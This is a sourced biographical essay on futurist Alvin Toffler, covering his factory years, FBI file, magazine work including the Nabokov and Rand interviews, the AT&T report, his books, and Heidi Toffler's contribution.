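# Alvin Toffler: from factory worker and journalist to futurist

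## Student, factory worker and labor reporter, 1928–1957

Alvin Toffler (1928–2016) was an American journalist and author who became one of the best-known futurists of the twentieth century. Futurists are writers or researchers who study possible futures and how societies might prepare for them or choose among them. Toffler made his name with *Future Shock* (1970), a worldwide bestseller, and completed a trilogy with *The Third Wave* (1980) and *Powershift* (1990). "Future shock" is his term for the disorientation people suffer when their own society changes too fast. He attributed it to "too much change in too short a time" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). He modeled the idea on culture shock, the confusion of a traveler in a foreign country, but people suffer future shock without leaving home. His wife, Heidi Toffler, worked with him on the books.

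Most published accounts of Toffler's youth are based on what he said about it himself. He discussed it at length in a 2006 interview, which Keith Schneider used in his 2016 New York Times obituary. The other main source is a 400-page FBI file with entries from 1953 to 1971, which Gizmodo, a technology news site, obtained from the National Archives under the Freedom of Information Act. Toffler described himself as a would-be novelist looking for material, while FBI agents thought he was a Communist organizer. Most of the facts are consistent with both accounts, but some of the dates don't match either one well.

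### Brooklyn and New York University

Toffler grew up in Brooklyn with a younger sister. His parents, Sam and Rose, were Jewish immigrants from Poland, and his father worked as a furrier. He told the Times that he had wanted to write since he was seven, and he credited an aunt and uncle who lived with the family and whom he called "Depression-era literary intellectuals."

Sources disagree about Toffler's birthday. The Los Angeles Times obituary, *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller ‘Future Shock,’ dies at 87* (2016), and the one in IndustryWeek, a manufacturing magazine, give October 4, 1928. Columbia University Rare Book and Manuscript Library's guide to the couple's archive, *Alvin and Heidi Toffler papers* (2025), and the Encyclopedia.com entry *Toffler, Alvin 1928-* give October 28. The guide and the entry also give the same wedding date, degree year and years for a later teaching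 post. Probably one borrowed from the other, or both from a common source, so they hardly count as independent evidence. October 4 looks likelier because both obituaries drew on information from Toffler's own firm, but only a birth certificate would settle it.

Toffler entered New York University in 1946 and, by his own account, cared more about political activism than grades. In 1948 he met Adelaide Elizabeth Farrell, known as Heidi, who had grown up in the Bronx. According to her Los Angeles Times obituary, *She saw the world to come*, the two shared an interest in social and political questions. The obituary says he was reading about Marxism, she championed women's rights, and they eagerly took up the bohemian life of postwar Greenwich Village. IndustryWeek described her as starting graduate study in linguistics when they met, which would have been early, since she turned nineteen that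 August.

Toffler and his future wife, Heidi, both worked for the Progressive Party in 1948, according to the journalist John Judis, who interviewed Toffler for the New Republic in 1995. The party ran former vice president Henry Wallace for president and attracted Communists as well as many non-Communists. FBI agents later added to their file an item from the Communist newspaper, the Daily Worker, about Toffler opposing attacks on students in New York.

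Sources disagree about whether and when Toffler graduated. Columbia's archivists and the Encyclopedia.com entry record a B.A. in 1949. The Times gave 1950, and Shelf Awareness' *Rediscover* (2016) specified an English degree in that year. IndustryWeek wrote that the couple "dropped out" and moved to Cleveland, but this is probably a garbled account of their decision, reported in the Times, not to do further graduate work. Every other source that mentions his education says he graduated. The year is harder to determine. He started in 1946, so a four-year degree would have ended in 1950. He could have finished in 1949 by taking summer courses, but that fits poorly with his description of himself as an indifferent student. The university's records would settle the question. The year affects the dating of his factory work, because writers have counted those years from graduation.

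### The Cleveland factories

The couple moved to Cleveland in 1950 and married there on April 29. Toffler worked as a welder and as a millwright, a tradesman who installs and repairs factory machinery. Heidi Toffler worked on an assembly line in an aluminum foundry, where she became a shop steward, the union's representative on the factory floor. He later compared his impulse to do factory work to the one that had sent John Steinbeck to pick grapes and Jack London to sea, the Los Angeles Times reported. In the evenings he wrote poetry and fiction, but he concluded that he was good at neither. The Times also reported a broken vertebra during these years.

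He spoke well of the experience. In a 1998 interview with the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, quoted by IndustryWeek, he called factory work "a postgraduate education" and said it had taught the couple that factory workers were no less intelligent than people in white shirts. Jewish News' *Future Shock author Alvin Toffler dies at 87* quoted him as saying, "I got a realistic picture of how things really are made." The Los Angeles Times traced to this period his later observation that laborers lost their jobs first to machines and then to lower-paid workers overseas.

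Accounts differ slightly on how long the factory work lasted. Shelf Awareness reported that the Tofflers worked on assembly lines for "the first five years after graduation." The Los Angeles Times, citing Toffler Associates, the consulting firm that he and his wife later founded, reported that he spent five years as a welder. In 1998, Toffler said that he and his wife had done factory work for "four or five years."

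Toffler himself did factory work for less than five years. He arrived in Cleveland in 1950 and got a job at a trade magazine in 1954. According to the FBI file, he joined the Army in March 1952 and was honorably discharged that summer, which takes three to six months off the total. If he began factory work around the time of the wedding, he did it for at least three years and at most about four and a half. Even if he started at the beginning of 1950 and moved to the magazine at the end of 1954, the total would be under five years. Time lost to the back injury or to unemployment would shorten it further. Heidi Toffler may have stayed in the foundry longer than he stayed in the shops, but no source gives an end date for her factory work, and their daughter Karen was born in 1954.

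Toffler's wife, Heidi, worked on the assembly line, so descriptions of him as an assembly-line worker also need correcting. He was a millwright, and a millwright moves around a plant fixing whatever has broken, which gives a different view of mass production from that of a worker at a fixed station.

The Army gave a "medical disability" involving back and leg pain as the reason for the discharge. The broken vertebra may well have been the cause, but that link does not appear in the accounts.

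### Industry and Welding, then Labor's Daily

In 1954, Toffler applied for a job at the magazine Industry and Welding (later Welding Design & Fabrication), where his experience as a welder was an obvious advantage. He left the factory to work there as an assistant editor. FBI informants reported that by 1955 he was afraid of losing the position.

He then moved into the labor press, the newspapers published by or for trade unions, with a job at Labor's Daily. The Reuther Library's catalog record, *Labor's Daily* (2014), dates the paper from 1953 to 1958 and describes it as "Supported by the International Typographical Union." IndustryWeek reported that he spent "several more years in Cleveland" before this move, but the FBI file places him in Bettendorf, Iowa, by December 1955, which leaves less than two years at the welding magazine.

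That union, the ITU, represented the printers who set type for newspapers. Time's *The Press* described how it also started its own dailies in twelve towns where the publisher of the only newspaper had refused to deal with the union. The union's executive council explained that it meant to hurt an unreasonable employer in "his most sensitive spot —his pocketbook." A rival daily would take readers and advertising from the nonunion paper until its owner came to terms.

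Judging by its name, Labor's Daily was written for union members in general rather than to put pressure on one stubborn publisher, but the same union, the ITU, funded it. A union was therefore paying Toffler while he learned to report on unions. Union funding did not make the paper Communist. The ITU was famous among political scientists for its internal democracy, with two standing parties that competed for office. *Union Democracy* (1957), by Seymour Martin Lipset and his coauthors, is about the ITU.

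The job lasted until 1957, when Toffler moved to Washington. The FBI followed him there.

### The FBI file

Gizmodo's article is the main published account of the file, but it contains several errors. It names Herbert Hoover, the former president, as director of the FBI instead of J. Edgar Hoover. It places the Tofflers in the Chicago branch of a youth organization, although nearly everything else it reports from that period happened in Cleveland. It also misnames Toffler's trade magazine as "Industrial Welding." These errors are small and don't affect the main story, but they are reason not to rely on any single date in the article. Gizmodo posted the whole file on Archive.org in two parts, so readers can check it.

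The Cleveland office opened the file in 1953. Agents recorded that both Tofflers belonged to the Communist Party and were involved in the Labor Youth League, a Communist-aligned youth organization. They also recorded that Alvin Toffler edited *New Challenge*, a Cleveland version of the League's national publication. The agents accused him of "false statements" about his employment between the late 1940s and 1953. He had said he was a farmhand in Forsyth, New York, but they believed he had really been organizing and giving instruction in "Marxist-Leninist-Stalinist philosophy."

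Agents watching Toffler noted his height, weight and relatives, and even recorded when his car was parked near a meeting. Four agents photographed him on October 22, 1954. One meeting in the file, on June 9, 1954, concerned vandalism and terrorism against Black residents of otherwise all-white neighborhoods in Cleveland. Gizmodo found nothing in the entry that tied the meeting to Communists. An agent also telephoned Toffler's mother, pretended to be an old friend from work, and asked about her son's summer plans.

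For a time Toffler was on the FBI's DETCOM list of people to arrest in a national emergency, presumably a war with the Soviet Union. In June 1955 someone in the Bureau noted that he was probably not important enough to be on it. A memo of December 19, 1955 kept him on the list but removed him from a separate list of possible saboteurs.

Much of this came from informants, whose reports need to be read with caution. A 1950s report on another man, Donald L. West, shows how the FBI presented such sources. The Bureau identified one only as "Confidential Informant T-1" and vouched for all its informants at once with the stock phrase that they had "furnished reliable information in the past." An informant's past reliability does not establish that a particular claim is true, and a reader today cannot learn how T-1 knew something or what T-1 stood to gain by reporting it. Released files can also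 be incomplete, and the FBI's own guide for researchers explains why the Bureau withholds certain information.

An informant's report is therefore good evidence of what the Bureau had heard and when. It is decent evidence of easily observed facts, such as an address, a job or attendance at a meeting, but poor evidence of belief and intention. In Toffler's file, for example, informants reported during 1955 that he was thinking of leaving the Communist-affiliated groups, but also that he and his wife were actively recruiting for them. He may have been undecided, the reports may have described different months, or one of the informants may have been wrong.

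Toffler's own statements lend some support to the informants' claims that he belonged to the Communist Party. He told FBI agents in 1958 that he was no longer a Marxist. Judis concluded from the 1995 interview, partly from what he called "coy hints," that Toffler had either belonged to the Party or worked very closely with it. In the same interview, Toffler recalled that he used to regard Trotskyists, the Party's rivals on the left, as the "bad guys," which was the orthodox Communist view.

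The critic James Woudhuysen had been blunter in *Exiled to Malibu* (1980), his review of *The Third Wave* in *Design*. He wrote that the Tofflers had been Communist Party union organizers for five years, at a car factory and a steel foundry. He gave no source, but the review includes remarks that Toffler made "privately," so Toffler may have told him. The details are still doubtful, because other accounts put Heidi Toffler in an aluminum foundry and the five-year figure has the problem already described.

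The most detailed and most hostile testimony about the couple's Communist past is a bitter essay by Billy Rojas (2019), *Preview of article for "After Shock," about the life of Alvin Toffler*. Rojas wrote that the couple told him about that past one evening in January 1975, just after he had started work as Toffler's research assistant, and that they were terrified it would come out. He later broke with Toffler, demanded that he confess publicly, and believed that Toffler had blacklisted him in revenge. Rojas also had the impression that the Army had given Toffler a less than honorable discharge for subversive activities. FBI agents collecting evidence of subversion would probably have noticed that, but they recorded an honorable discharge on medical grounds. People who had no quarrel with Toffler agree with Rojas that the couple had a Communist past.

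This evidence makes it very likely that both Tofflers were Party members in the early 1950s. It is less clear whether they went into the factories for political reasons. Many young people wanted to organize workers or become the next Steinbeck, and it was easy to want both, since Steinbeck wrote about migrant labor. The Steinbeck story is probably true, and it was also the safer part of the explanation for a public figure to give during the Cold War.

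The Tofflers' later futurism resembles Marxism. Mother Jones' *Newt's New-Age Love Gurus* called it a Marxist formulation at heart and cited Judis's observation that they saw history, as Marx did, "as consisting of progressive stages." The article traced this formulation to their experience on Ohio assembly lines, but the factory is an unlikely source because Toffler was interested in Marx before he became a welder.

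Letters in the Tofflers' papers at Columbia might fill in the rest, but the first box of correspondence has items from 1950 to 1952 and from 1954 onward, with nothing listed for 1953, the year the FBI opened its file. The Tofflers gave the papers to the university in 1987, and the library lifted the last restrictions in July 2019, a few months after Heidi Toffler's death.

By May 1957 Toffler was living in Falls Church, Virginia, and the FBI had decided to question him about "communist infiltration" of labor unions. Two agents, Elmer Lee Todd and John Joseph Bagley, came to his door on September 24. He seemed surprised and "slightly nervous" to them, and declined to talk. A second attempt on November 1 also failed. By December the agents admitted that they did not know his current politics. Communist Party informants around Washington were not familiar with him, which is weak evidence that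 he had left the party.

The agents pressed harder in November 1958. Toffler was by then a freelance writer who interviewed people for a living, and they suggested that it was hypocritical of him to refuse an interview himself. They also appealed to patriotism and national security. He then told them that he was no longer a Marxist and that he would not inform on others. They asked for written statements from both Tofflers listing the organizations they had joined and the people they had known, and he repeated that he would name no one.

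In January 1959 Toffler gave the FBI agents a statement in which he recounted his life, played down his part in left-wing organizing, and named no Communists. He also told them that he and his wife had known about the surveillance. That same month Coronet magazine published his article "Washington's Electronic Eavesdroppers," and the FBI put a copy in his file. Toffler wanted the visits to stop, which gave him a reason to understate his activism, so his account deserves about as much caution as the informants' more dramatic one.

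In February 1959 the FBI decided that the Tofflers were no threat to the United States. It returned to the file in 1971 over a matter involving Alvin Toffler's passport. By then *Future Shock* had made him famous, and agents noted that another attempt to interview him might embarrass the Bureau.

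## Washington, Fortune, Playboy and research for companies, 1957–1970

Labor's Daily, the printers' union paper, sent Toffler to Washington in 1957 to cover labor news, according to Keith Schneider's New York Times obituary. When the paper closed the next year, Toffler already had other work. He had attended White House press conferences in 1957 as a political reporter for the Gazette and Daily of York, Pennsylvania, according to an FBI file obtained by Gizmodo. The Gazette's publisher, J. W. Gitt, had backed Henry Wallace for president in 1948, as had the Tofflers. Toffler was in Washington for only about two years, though some biographical sketches say he was a White House correspondent for three.

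He also sold articles to national magazines. In 1959, the general-interest monthly Coronet published his "Washington's Electronic Eavesdroppers." The FBI was still investigating Toffler at the time, although Gizmodo's account of his file contains no evidence of a wiretap or hidden microphone.

### The Toffler papers

The inventory of the Alvin and Heidi Toffler papers at Columbia University's Rare Book and Manuscript Library is the best guide to what else he was working on. The collection covers 1955 to 1984 and fills 263 boxes, or 110 linear feet. The first 83 boxes, which hold letters, phone messages and business files, were to stay closed until both Tofflers and their daughter Karen had died, so they opened only in 2019. The library also has 72 uncataloged cartons of later additions.

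Many of the folder headings fit a Washington labor reporter, such as Teamsters union president James Hoffa, labor racketeering, Senator John McClellan (who led the Senate's investigation of racketeering), the filibuster, natural gas and Soviet ambassador M. A. Menshikov. Others look like ideas for popular magazines, including orthodontics, quadruplets, toys, migrant child labor and "Lady Legislators." Six folders cover water pollution. Toffler labeled some material "used" or "not used." The orthodontics material includes both kinds, while two folders on "Zanuck, D.," presumably the film producer Darryl Zanuck, contain only research he never used.

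The list of folders shows what Toffler collected, but not which folders led to articles, whether a magazine printed them, or how much of the research Heidi Toffler did. The Hoffa folder might hold interview notes or just newspaper clippings. Most of the office files are undated, so some of these subjects may belong to the 1960s or later. Three boxes of clippings and magazines include his published articles from 1955 on, and a biographer could match them against the folders.

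### Fortune and The Culture Consumers

In 1959 Toffler proposed an article to the business magazine Fortune on the economics of the public's growing interest in the arts. The editors rejected it but invited him to New York for an interview, then hired him to write about labor. His background in factories and the labor press probably mattered more than the proposal, since few writers at a business magazine had similar experience.

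Sources disagree about his title at Fortune. Schneider called him the magazine's "labor editor and columnist." Both of Encyclopedia.com's entries on him, *Toffler, Alvin 1928-* and *Toffler, Alvin*, list him as an associate editor. According to EBSCO's *Alvin Toffler*, he began as a labor columnist and later also wrote about business and management. The most likely explanation is that associate editor was his rank on the masthead and labor was his beat.

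It is less clear when he left Fortune. Both Encyclopedia.com entries give 1961, while Schneider and Gizmodo give 1962. The two entries probably share a source, and Gizmodo's writer had read Schneider's obituary, so each date has weaker support than two sources would suggest. A departure around the end of 1961 would explain the disagreement, and the mastheads in old issues would probably show when his name disappeared. He had certainly left by March 1963, when he was in Switzerland on an assignment for Playboy.

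Toffler wrote his first book, *The Culture Consumers: A Study of Art and Affluence in America* (1964), on the idea that Fortune had rejected. The Literary Guild, a book club, picked it for its members. In *Future Shock Explores the Impact of Change*, Myers (2023) wrote that Toffler documented changes in how Americans paid for and experienced the arts, and held that the variety of art balanced the uniformity of industrial production.

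His research files for the book have headings such as business, government, bureaucracy, Canada and "Culture hucksters," so he kept the economic angle of the original proposal. The office files also include "Art and automation" and two folders on the arts in Detroit. The reviews in his papers date from 1964 to 1966 and from 1971 and 1973, and there is publicity material from Random House from 1973. Presumably Random House, which published *Future Shock*, reissued the earlier book once Toffler was famous.

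### The Playboy interviews

After Fortune, Toffler worked as a freelancer, with Heidi Toffler as his editor and adviser. His best-known magazine pieces from these years are two long Playboy interviews with Russian-born novelists, Vladimir Nabokov in January 1964 and Ayn Rand in March. Both interviews were printed as conversations, but Nabokov and Rand had unusual control over the text.

Nabokov was famous for *Lolita* (1955), a novel narrated by a man obsessed with a twelve-year-old girl. He explained how the interview worked in a note he added when he reprinted it in his collection *Strong Opinions*. The note now also heads an online text of the interview (1964). Nabokov wrote out every word of his answers in longhand, had them typed, and gave the typescript to Toffler, who visited him in Montreux, Switzerland, in mid-March 1963. Toffler must have sent him most of the questions ahead of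 time. Nabokov wrote that both sides took great trouble to create "the illusion of a spontaneous conversation."

The note changes how some of the exchanges read. When Toffler asked whether he had ever been psychoanalyzed, Nabokov replied, "Have I been what?" and, after a clarification, "Why, good God?" By his own account, he had written these surprised replies at his desk. Toffler also asked him to read from some notes for a work in progress. Nabokov refused, but offered a box of index cards that he had discarded while writing *Pale Fire* and invited Toffler to help himself. He had also prepared the page of odd and funny fragments that follows.

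Toffler contributed the questions, which show a lot of reading. He asked whether Nabokov regretted writing *Lolita*, whether he liked Stanley Kubrick's film of it, why he had never owned a house in America and whether he wrote standing up. He also put critics' complaints to Nabokov directly. When he asked whether Nabokov had an unhealthy interest in young girls, he cited scenes from two of the less famous novels, *Invitation to a Beheading* and *Bend Sinister*. He made at least one mistake, quoting Nabokov as finding nothing more exhilarating than "American Philistine vulgarity." Nabokov pointed out that he had written about philistine vulgarity in general and saw no difference between the American and European kinds. Schneider reported that people considered the interview one of the magazine's best. Much of the credit belongs to Nabokov, who in effect wrote an essay in response to good questions.

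Rand, who wrote *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), had built a philosophy she called Objectivism, which defends reason, self-interest and capitalism. In the interview, which The Great Ideas Online reprinted in 2007 as *Interview with Ayn Rand*, Toffler first asked what she wanted to accomplish and what the premises of her philosophy were. He later asked what place it had for compassion, and whether its principles would forbid someone to step in front of a bullet to protect another person. Rand said that compassion was proper toward innocent victims but not toward the morally guilty, and that her principles would not necessarily forbid stepping in front of the bullet.

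Playboy's introduction, which the Australian free-market foundation Mannkal has reprinted, describes "a series of intellectually electric conversations," with Rand pausing only to puff on cigarettes in an engraved holder. The conversations did take place, but the printed text differs from them. Don Hauptman, who bought the magazine's file on the interview when Playboy auctioned it in 2003, studied Rand's correspondence with the editors and found that she "rewrote the interview's questions as well as her answers," according to a bookseller's listing, Biblio's *Ayn Rand*. It is therefore risky to quote the questions as Toffler's. The first one describes her work as "a carefully engineered, internally consistent world view," which could be his wording or hers.

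Rand's admirers value the interview for its reach. According to a 2015 introduction on the blog Pomoland, Playboy was one of the first mass-circulation outlets to let her explain her philosophy at length, from metaphysics to sex and politics. The Ayn Rand Archives noted that Playboy reprinted the interview in August 2012 as one of its most enduring. It is also a clear introduction to Objectivism, though that may be due as much to Rand's rewriting as to Toffler's interviewing.

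### Studies for IBM, Xerox and AT&T

Toffler was also taking commissions from large companies. IBM hired him to write a report on how computers would affect society and organizations. The work put him in touch with many of the early theorists of artificial intelligence, according to EBSCO, which names none of them. Xerox then asked him to write about its research laboratory, probably not the Palo Alto center, which opened only in 1970. The Toffler papers have two folders labeled "IBM automation" and two labeled "Xerox," but the inventory doesn't date them or show whether they contain the finished reports.

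John Judis, in his 1995 New Republic profile, wrote that the studies for IBM, Xerox and AT&T anticipated technological unemployment and bureaucratic paralysis by decades. That is generous, since people were already arguing about automation and jobs when Toffler was a labor reporter, and we would need to read the reports to know what he added. The studies' value to his later work is clearer, because Toffler had no scientific training and Myers credited the consulting with giving him access to leading scientists and helping him research *Future Shock*.

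Toffler did a bigger job for AT&T, which he advised in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The company owned the Bell System, which consisted of local telephone companies across most of the country, the long-distance network, Bell Laboratories and the manufacturer Western Electric. In November 1972 he completed a report, *Social Dynamics and the Bell System*, with help from Marilyn Shapiro. McGraw-Hill published it as the core of *The Adaptive Corporation*, which reached bookstores in the fall of 1984 with a 1985 copyright date.

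According to the standard story, Toffler told AT&T to break itself up more than a decade before the government forced it to. He told a version of it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Futurist Toffler calls for 'de-massifying' of schools* (1984). He said he had realized that his client would have to break up and wrote this in his report, but "they hated it. It was absolute blasphemy."

He was more modest in the book, where he wrote that he had suggested "as delicately as I could" that Bell might spin off its local telephone companies. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1984), who quoted the phrase, found the suggestion "very cagily put" next to Toffler's "flashier visions." The reviewer also thought he had been right to recommend flexibility and employee participation, and called the report a shrewd piece of forecasting.

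The dates and details support Toffler. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, two years after the report, and the breakup took effect in 1984. A. Michael Noll explained in *Why the former Bell system breakup was wrong* that the government had originally wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric. With the department's agreement, AT&T instead kept Western Electric and gave up its local telephone companies, the part Toffler had picked out.

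But "might spin off" is weaker than telling a company to break itself up. Both accounts of the advice also come from Toffler in 1984, when events had just made him look right. It is fair to say only that in 1972 he cautiously raised the possibility of the split that happened twelve years later. It should be possible to check even this in the Toffler papers, which include the 1972 text on microform and a research file called "1985 Bell Organization."

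### "The Future as a Way of Life" and the teaching posts

Toffler traced the idea of future shock to his years in Washington. In a 1994 interview with New Scientist, he recalled that he and Heidi had watched Congress for several years and concluded that 99 percent of what politicians do is keep old systems running. The birth control pill, commercial jet travel and near-universal television had arrived between about 1955 and 1960, but the political system "seemed totally blind" to such changes.

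In the early 1960s he also got to know people who studied the future for a living. According to Judis, they included the economist Kenneth Boulding, the social scientist Bertram Gross and a group at RAND, a research organization whose early work was advising the Air Force. Myers writes that Heidi Toffler worked for a time at a behavioral science and business library in Washington, which would have been useful to the couple as they began reading social science.

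The result was "The Future as a Way of Life," an article that Toffler published in Horizon in 1965. Horizon had been a quarterly since the winter of 1964, according to its own index (1966), although Judis called it a monthly. In the article, Toffler introduced the term "future shock" and the analogy with culture shock. He asked readers to imagine a whole society, including its weakest and most traditional members, "suddenly transported into this new world." Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016) quoted the passage in which he wrote that the outcome would be mass disorientation.

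The analogy is weak because a traveler changes cultures within hours, while a society changes over years and its members have some time to adjust. Toffler's case depended on change speeding up until people could no longer keep pace, which he could only assert in a magazine article. Random House gave him a $15,000 contract to make the argument at book length, and he spent the next five years on it. He published pieces of the book along the way, and the copyright page of *Future Shock* (1970) credits Horizon, Redbook and Playboy.

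Universities and foundations took an interest in him during the same five years, although he had only a bachelor's degree. He taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1965 to 1967, and was a visiting professor at Cornell in 1969 and a visiting scholar at the Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social science research, in 1969–70. The Toffler papers also include files for every year from 1966 to 1972 on the Salzburg Seminar, a program in Austria for young professionals.

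He also wrote chapters for academic readers, in two collections that Gross edited and in *Values and the Future* (1969), edited by the philosophers Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher. He consulted for Educational Facilities Laboratories, an organization concerned with school buildings, and edited *The Schoolhouse in the City* (1968), which won an award for educational writing.

*Future Shock* came out in July 1970. Toffler's correspondence from January 1969 through that month fits in one box at Columbia, and the letters from the next four months fill another.

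## The books after 1970 and Heidi Toffler's part in them

In C-SPAN's *Creating a New Civilization* (1995), a television interview with both Tofflers, Alvin Toffler recalled expecting *Future Shock* to sell 30,000 or 40,000 copies. Random House had printed it fifteen times by April 1971, and Bantam brought out a paperback that August. In the same interview Toffler said it had sold over 5 million copies and was the fourth or fifth best-selling book of the 1970s. The Los Angeles Times obituary of Heidi Toffler also gave more than 5 million, perhaps following him, but the newspaper's *Futurist Takes Stock of the Present* (1990) gave an estimate of 7 million worldwide. Totals of 6 million and 15 million also circulate. Some of these numbers may cover only American copies and others every language. Over 5 million is the safest figure, since Toffler had no obvious reason to understate his sales.

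### The trilogy

In *Future Shock*, Toffler argued that the speed of change has effects of its own, whatever its direction. People's ties to things, places, organizations and one another were getting shorter, a condition he called transience. People also faced more situations their experience had not prepared them for, and more options than they could sensibly weigh. He held that there is a physical and mental limit to how much of this people can take, and that beyond it they become disoriented and make bad decisions. The sociologist William Ogburn had traced social stress to parts of society changing at different rates. Toffler added the gap between the pace of change around people and the pace at which they can respond.

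A decade later, in *The Third Wave*, Toffler (1980) turned from the speed of change to where it was leading. Agriculture began the First Wave about ten thousand years ago, industry began the Second about three hundred years ago, and he expected the Third to take a few decades. Industrial society depended on standardization, synchronization and centralization. Its successor would have renewable energy, more varied families, media for small audiences, "electronic cottages" where people worked from home, and more "prosumers," who produce things for their own use. Waves can overlap, and he attributed much political conflict to collisions between them.

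Toffler told C-SPAN that he and his wife had invented the language of the three waves. In the book, however, he credited the image to earlier writers, including the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, and mentioned a nineteenth-century author who had called one stage of westward migration the "third wave." He claimed only that applying the image to the present was new. He also wrote in the introduction that he had been a Marxist in his late teens and early twenties, a milder public admission than admitting Party membership would have been.

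*Powershift* (1990) is about who will control the changes still to come, according to its preface (quoted in Spinuzzi, 2010). Toffler argued that knowledge was replacing manual labor as the main economic resource, and that power was moving with it. His examples included patients who argue with their doctors and television networks losing viewers to new competitors. He got some of his material on how people manipulate information from a woman in prison, who told him that a prisoner with a complaint about a guard should have someone else write the letter. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), he defined knowledge to include unspoken assumptions and half-formed models as well as facts. That definition is so broad that a reader can easily find knowledge behind any shift of power, which makes his claim hard to test.

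### The later joint books

In *War and Anti-War* (1993), the Tofflers described the weapons and strategies they expected and how peacekeeping might change. *Creating a New Civilization* (1995) is a book of about 112 pages drawn largely from their earlier work. The Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank, first printed a small edition to circulate in the capital. The Tofflers argued that corporations and governments were stuck in industrial habits. On C-SPAN they made the same criticism of both political parties, saying that Democrats depended on the old manufacturing companies and unions and Republicans on a religious right that wanted the 1950s back.

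*Revolutionary Wealth* (2006) returns to the prosumer. Toffler told Lawrence Fisher of strategy+business that year that people create a great deal of value without being paid, by volunteering, writing free software or teaching a neighbor to use a computer, and that some of it flows into the money economy. Work can also move out of the money economy, as when owners of digital cameras do for themselves what they once paid Kodak to do. Toffler acknowledged that the economist Gary Becker had written in 1965 about the value of unpaid time. The Tofflers added the idea that paid and unpaid work are two halves of one system. They also warned that schools and governments were changing much more slowly than business, and that too large a gap could bring institutions down.

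### Controlling technology

Slaughter (2001), a futures scholar, considered the last four chapters of *Future Shock*, where Toffler proposed remedies, key to understanding the book. Two of these chapters contain Toffler's fullest statement on who should control technology.

In "Taming Technology," Toffler rejected any general halt to technology. He wrote, "We clearly need not less but more technology," and argued that turning back the clock would condemn billions of people to permanent misery. He objected that Western companies chose technologies for profit and communist governments chose them for growth and national power, and that both considered only the most immediate effects. He disagreed with radicals who blamed a ruling class for controlling technology badly. He thought that "no one is in charge," and that this was more dangerous.

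He wanted societies to put four questions to any major innovation before it spread:

1. What will it do to the natural environment, including far away and years later?
2. How will it change social life, culture and psychology over the long run, as the car changed cities and sexual customs?
3. How will it affect people's values? He proposed a new profession of "value impact forecasters" to study this.
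4. Will it speed up change in general?

He thought the last question was crucial to preventing future shock, because one invention sets off a chain of others. The controls would apply to the use of inventions and would not restrict research.

Toffler also proposed a technology ombudsman, a public agency that would investigate complaints about irresponsible uses of technology, publicize them and sue for damages. Since an ombudsman acts only after something has gone wrong, Toffler wanted advance review as well. Companies would study the likely consequences of their products, and might have to test them in a limited area and publish the results before selling them widely. He preferred self-regulation, but where it failed, a public agency could ask a court to delay an innovation.

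He suggested one firm rule for large projects: nobody should intervene in nature so suddenly that others cannot monitor the effects and correct them. Under this rule, the Aswan Dam in Egypt might be acceptable, because any salt damage to farmland would build up slowly, but a proposal to flood the interior of Brazil would not be.

The next chapter, "The Strategy of Social Futurism," is about who sets the goals. Toffler accused planners in both capitalist and communist countries of caring only about economics, looking only a few years ahead and deciding everything from the top. He backed a proposal by Bertram Gross and others for a Council of Social Advisers, which would report to the president on the quality of life. He also called for many more institutes to study the future.

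Toffler proposed anticipatory democracy as an alternative to top-down planning. Citizens would help set long-range goals and choose technologies through "social future assemblies" in neighborhoods, cities and nations. Members would serve for short periods, like jurors, and would represent places as well as groups such as industries, churches, women and students. A technical staff would tell them what each goal would cost. Millions more people could take part from home by responding to televised simulations. The assemblies would advise elected representatives rather than replace them.

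Toffler's case in *Future Shock* for these assemblies was more practical than moral. He argued that a fast-changing society needs quick information about whether its policies are working, and that plans made without excluded groups fail because those groups can disrupt the whole system. He admitted that he had no sure way to represent the poor or the inarticulate fairly. He also relied on better games and computers to reconcile people who wanted incompatible futures, which is optimistic because the problem is political. The two chapters also conflict somewhat, because in the first he let panels of behavioral scientists judge the social impact of new technology, and in the second he attacked rule by experts. The assemblies could resolve this by setting the standards the panels applied, but he did not say so explicitly.

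He made the same case in the documentary *Future Shock* (1972), directed by Alex Grasshoff and narrated on camera by Orson Welles. The film ends with Toffler's speech to college students, transcribed by Open Culture, in which he said, "We must begin to say 'No' to certain kinds of technology." But he also said in the speech that people could use technology to build a decent and democratic society. He took much the same position in *The Third Wave*, where he wrote approvingly of "techno-rebels," who first ask what kind of society they want and then choose their machines. In an interview published in 1983, he told the writer Charles Platt that such decisions "can no longer be left to scientific, business, or political elites."

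### Computers and intelligent machines

One choice Toffler posed in "Taming Technology" concerned OLIVER, a computer assistant that some experts were trying to develop and had named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. A simple version would answer questions, pay the rent and order flowers for a birthday. A more advanced one would study its owner's words and choices, work out the owner's values and make larger decisions. OLIVERs might attend meetings in their owners' place. Toffler asked whether people wanted a world full of them, on what terms, and who would have access, but he didn't answer these questions.

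Elsewhere in the book he took the side of artificial intelligence researchers against the critic Hubert Dreyfus, who had written that no program could play even amateur chess. Toffler recounted with some relish how Dreyfus then lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT. Toffler saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build humanoid machines that only elaborate tests could distinguish from people.

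Toffler wrote more about joining humans and machines. He cited a RAND study on when computers might take in human thoughts directly and use them to make decisions. The participants' median answer was 2020, though some said never. Computers were still a side topic in the book, and he conceded that he had "scarcely touched on the computer revolution."

### Heidi Toffler's part

Heidi Toffler (1929–2019) was four when her parents separated, and her mother, an immigrant from Rotterdam, supported the two of them. She wanted to be a doctor but believed a poor woman had no chance. Her New York Times obituary, *Heidi Toffler, Unsung Force Behind Futurist Books, Dies at 89*, reported that she took an English degree at Long Island University. Khanna and Khanna, in *The Annotated Toffler*, described her as a linguistics student at New York University when she met her husband. The accounts probably differ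 because she was taking summer classes at NYU when they met. She also did graduate work there, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Toffler, Heidi 1929-*.

In Cleveland, Heidi Toffler made light bulbs for General Electric for a year, then moved to the foundry for better pay. She was a United Auto Workers shop steward there for three years. When she learned that the city pool would not admit her Black coworkers, she moved the company picnic there, reasoning that the pool could not turn away 1,000 people. The Times described a march and protest. She left the foundry around January 1954, eight months pregnant with Karen. Her later job at the business library near Washington supported the family for a year and a half while her husband freelanced, and she worked on his articles in the evenings and on weekends.

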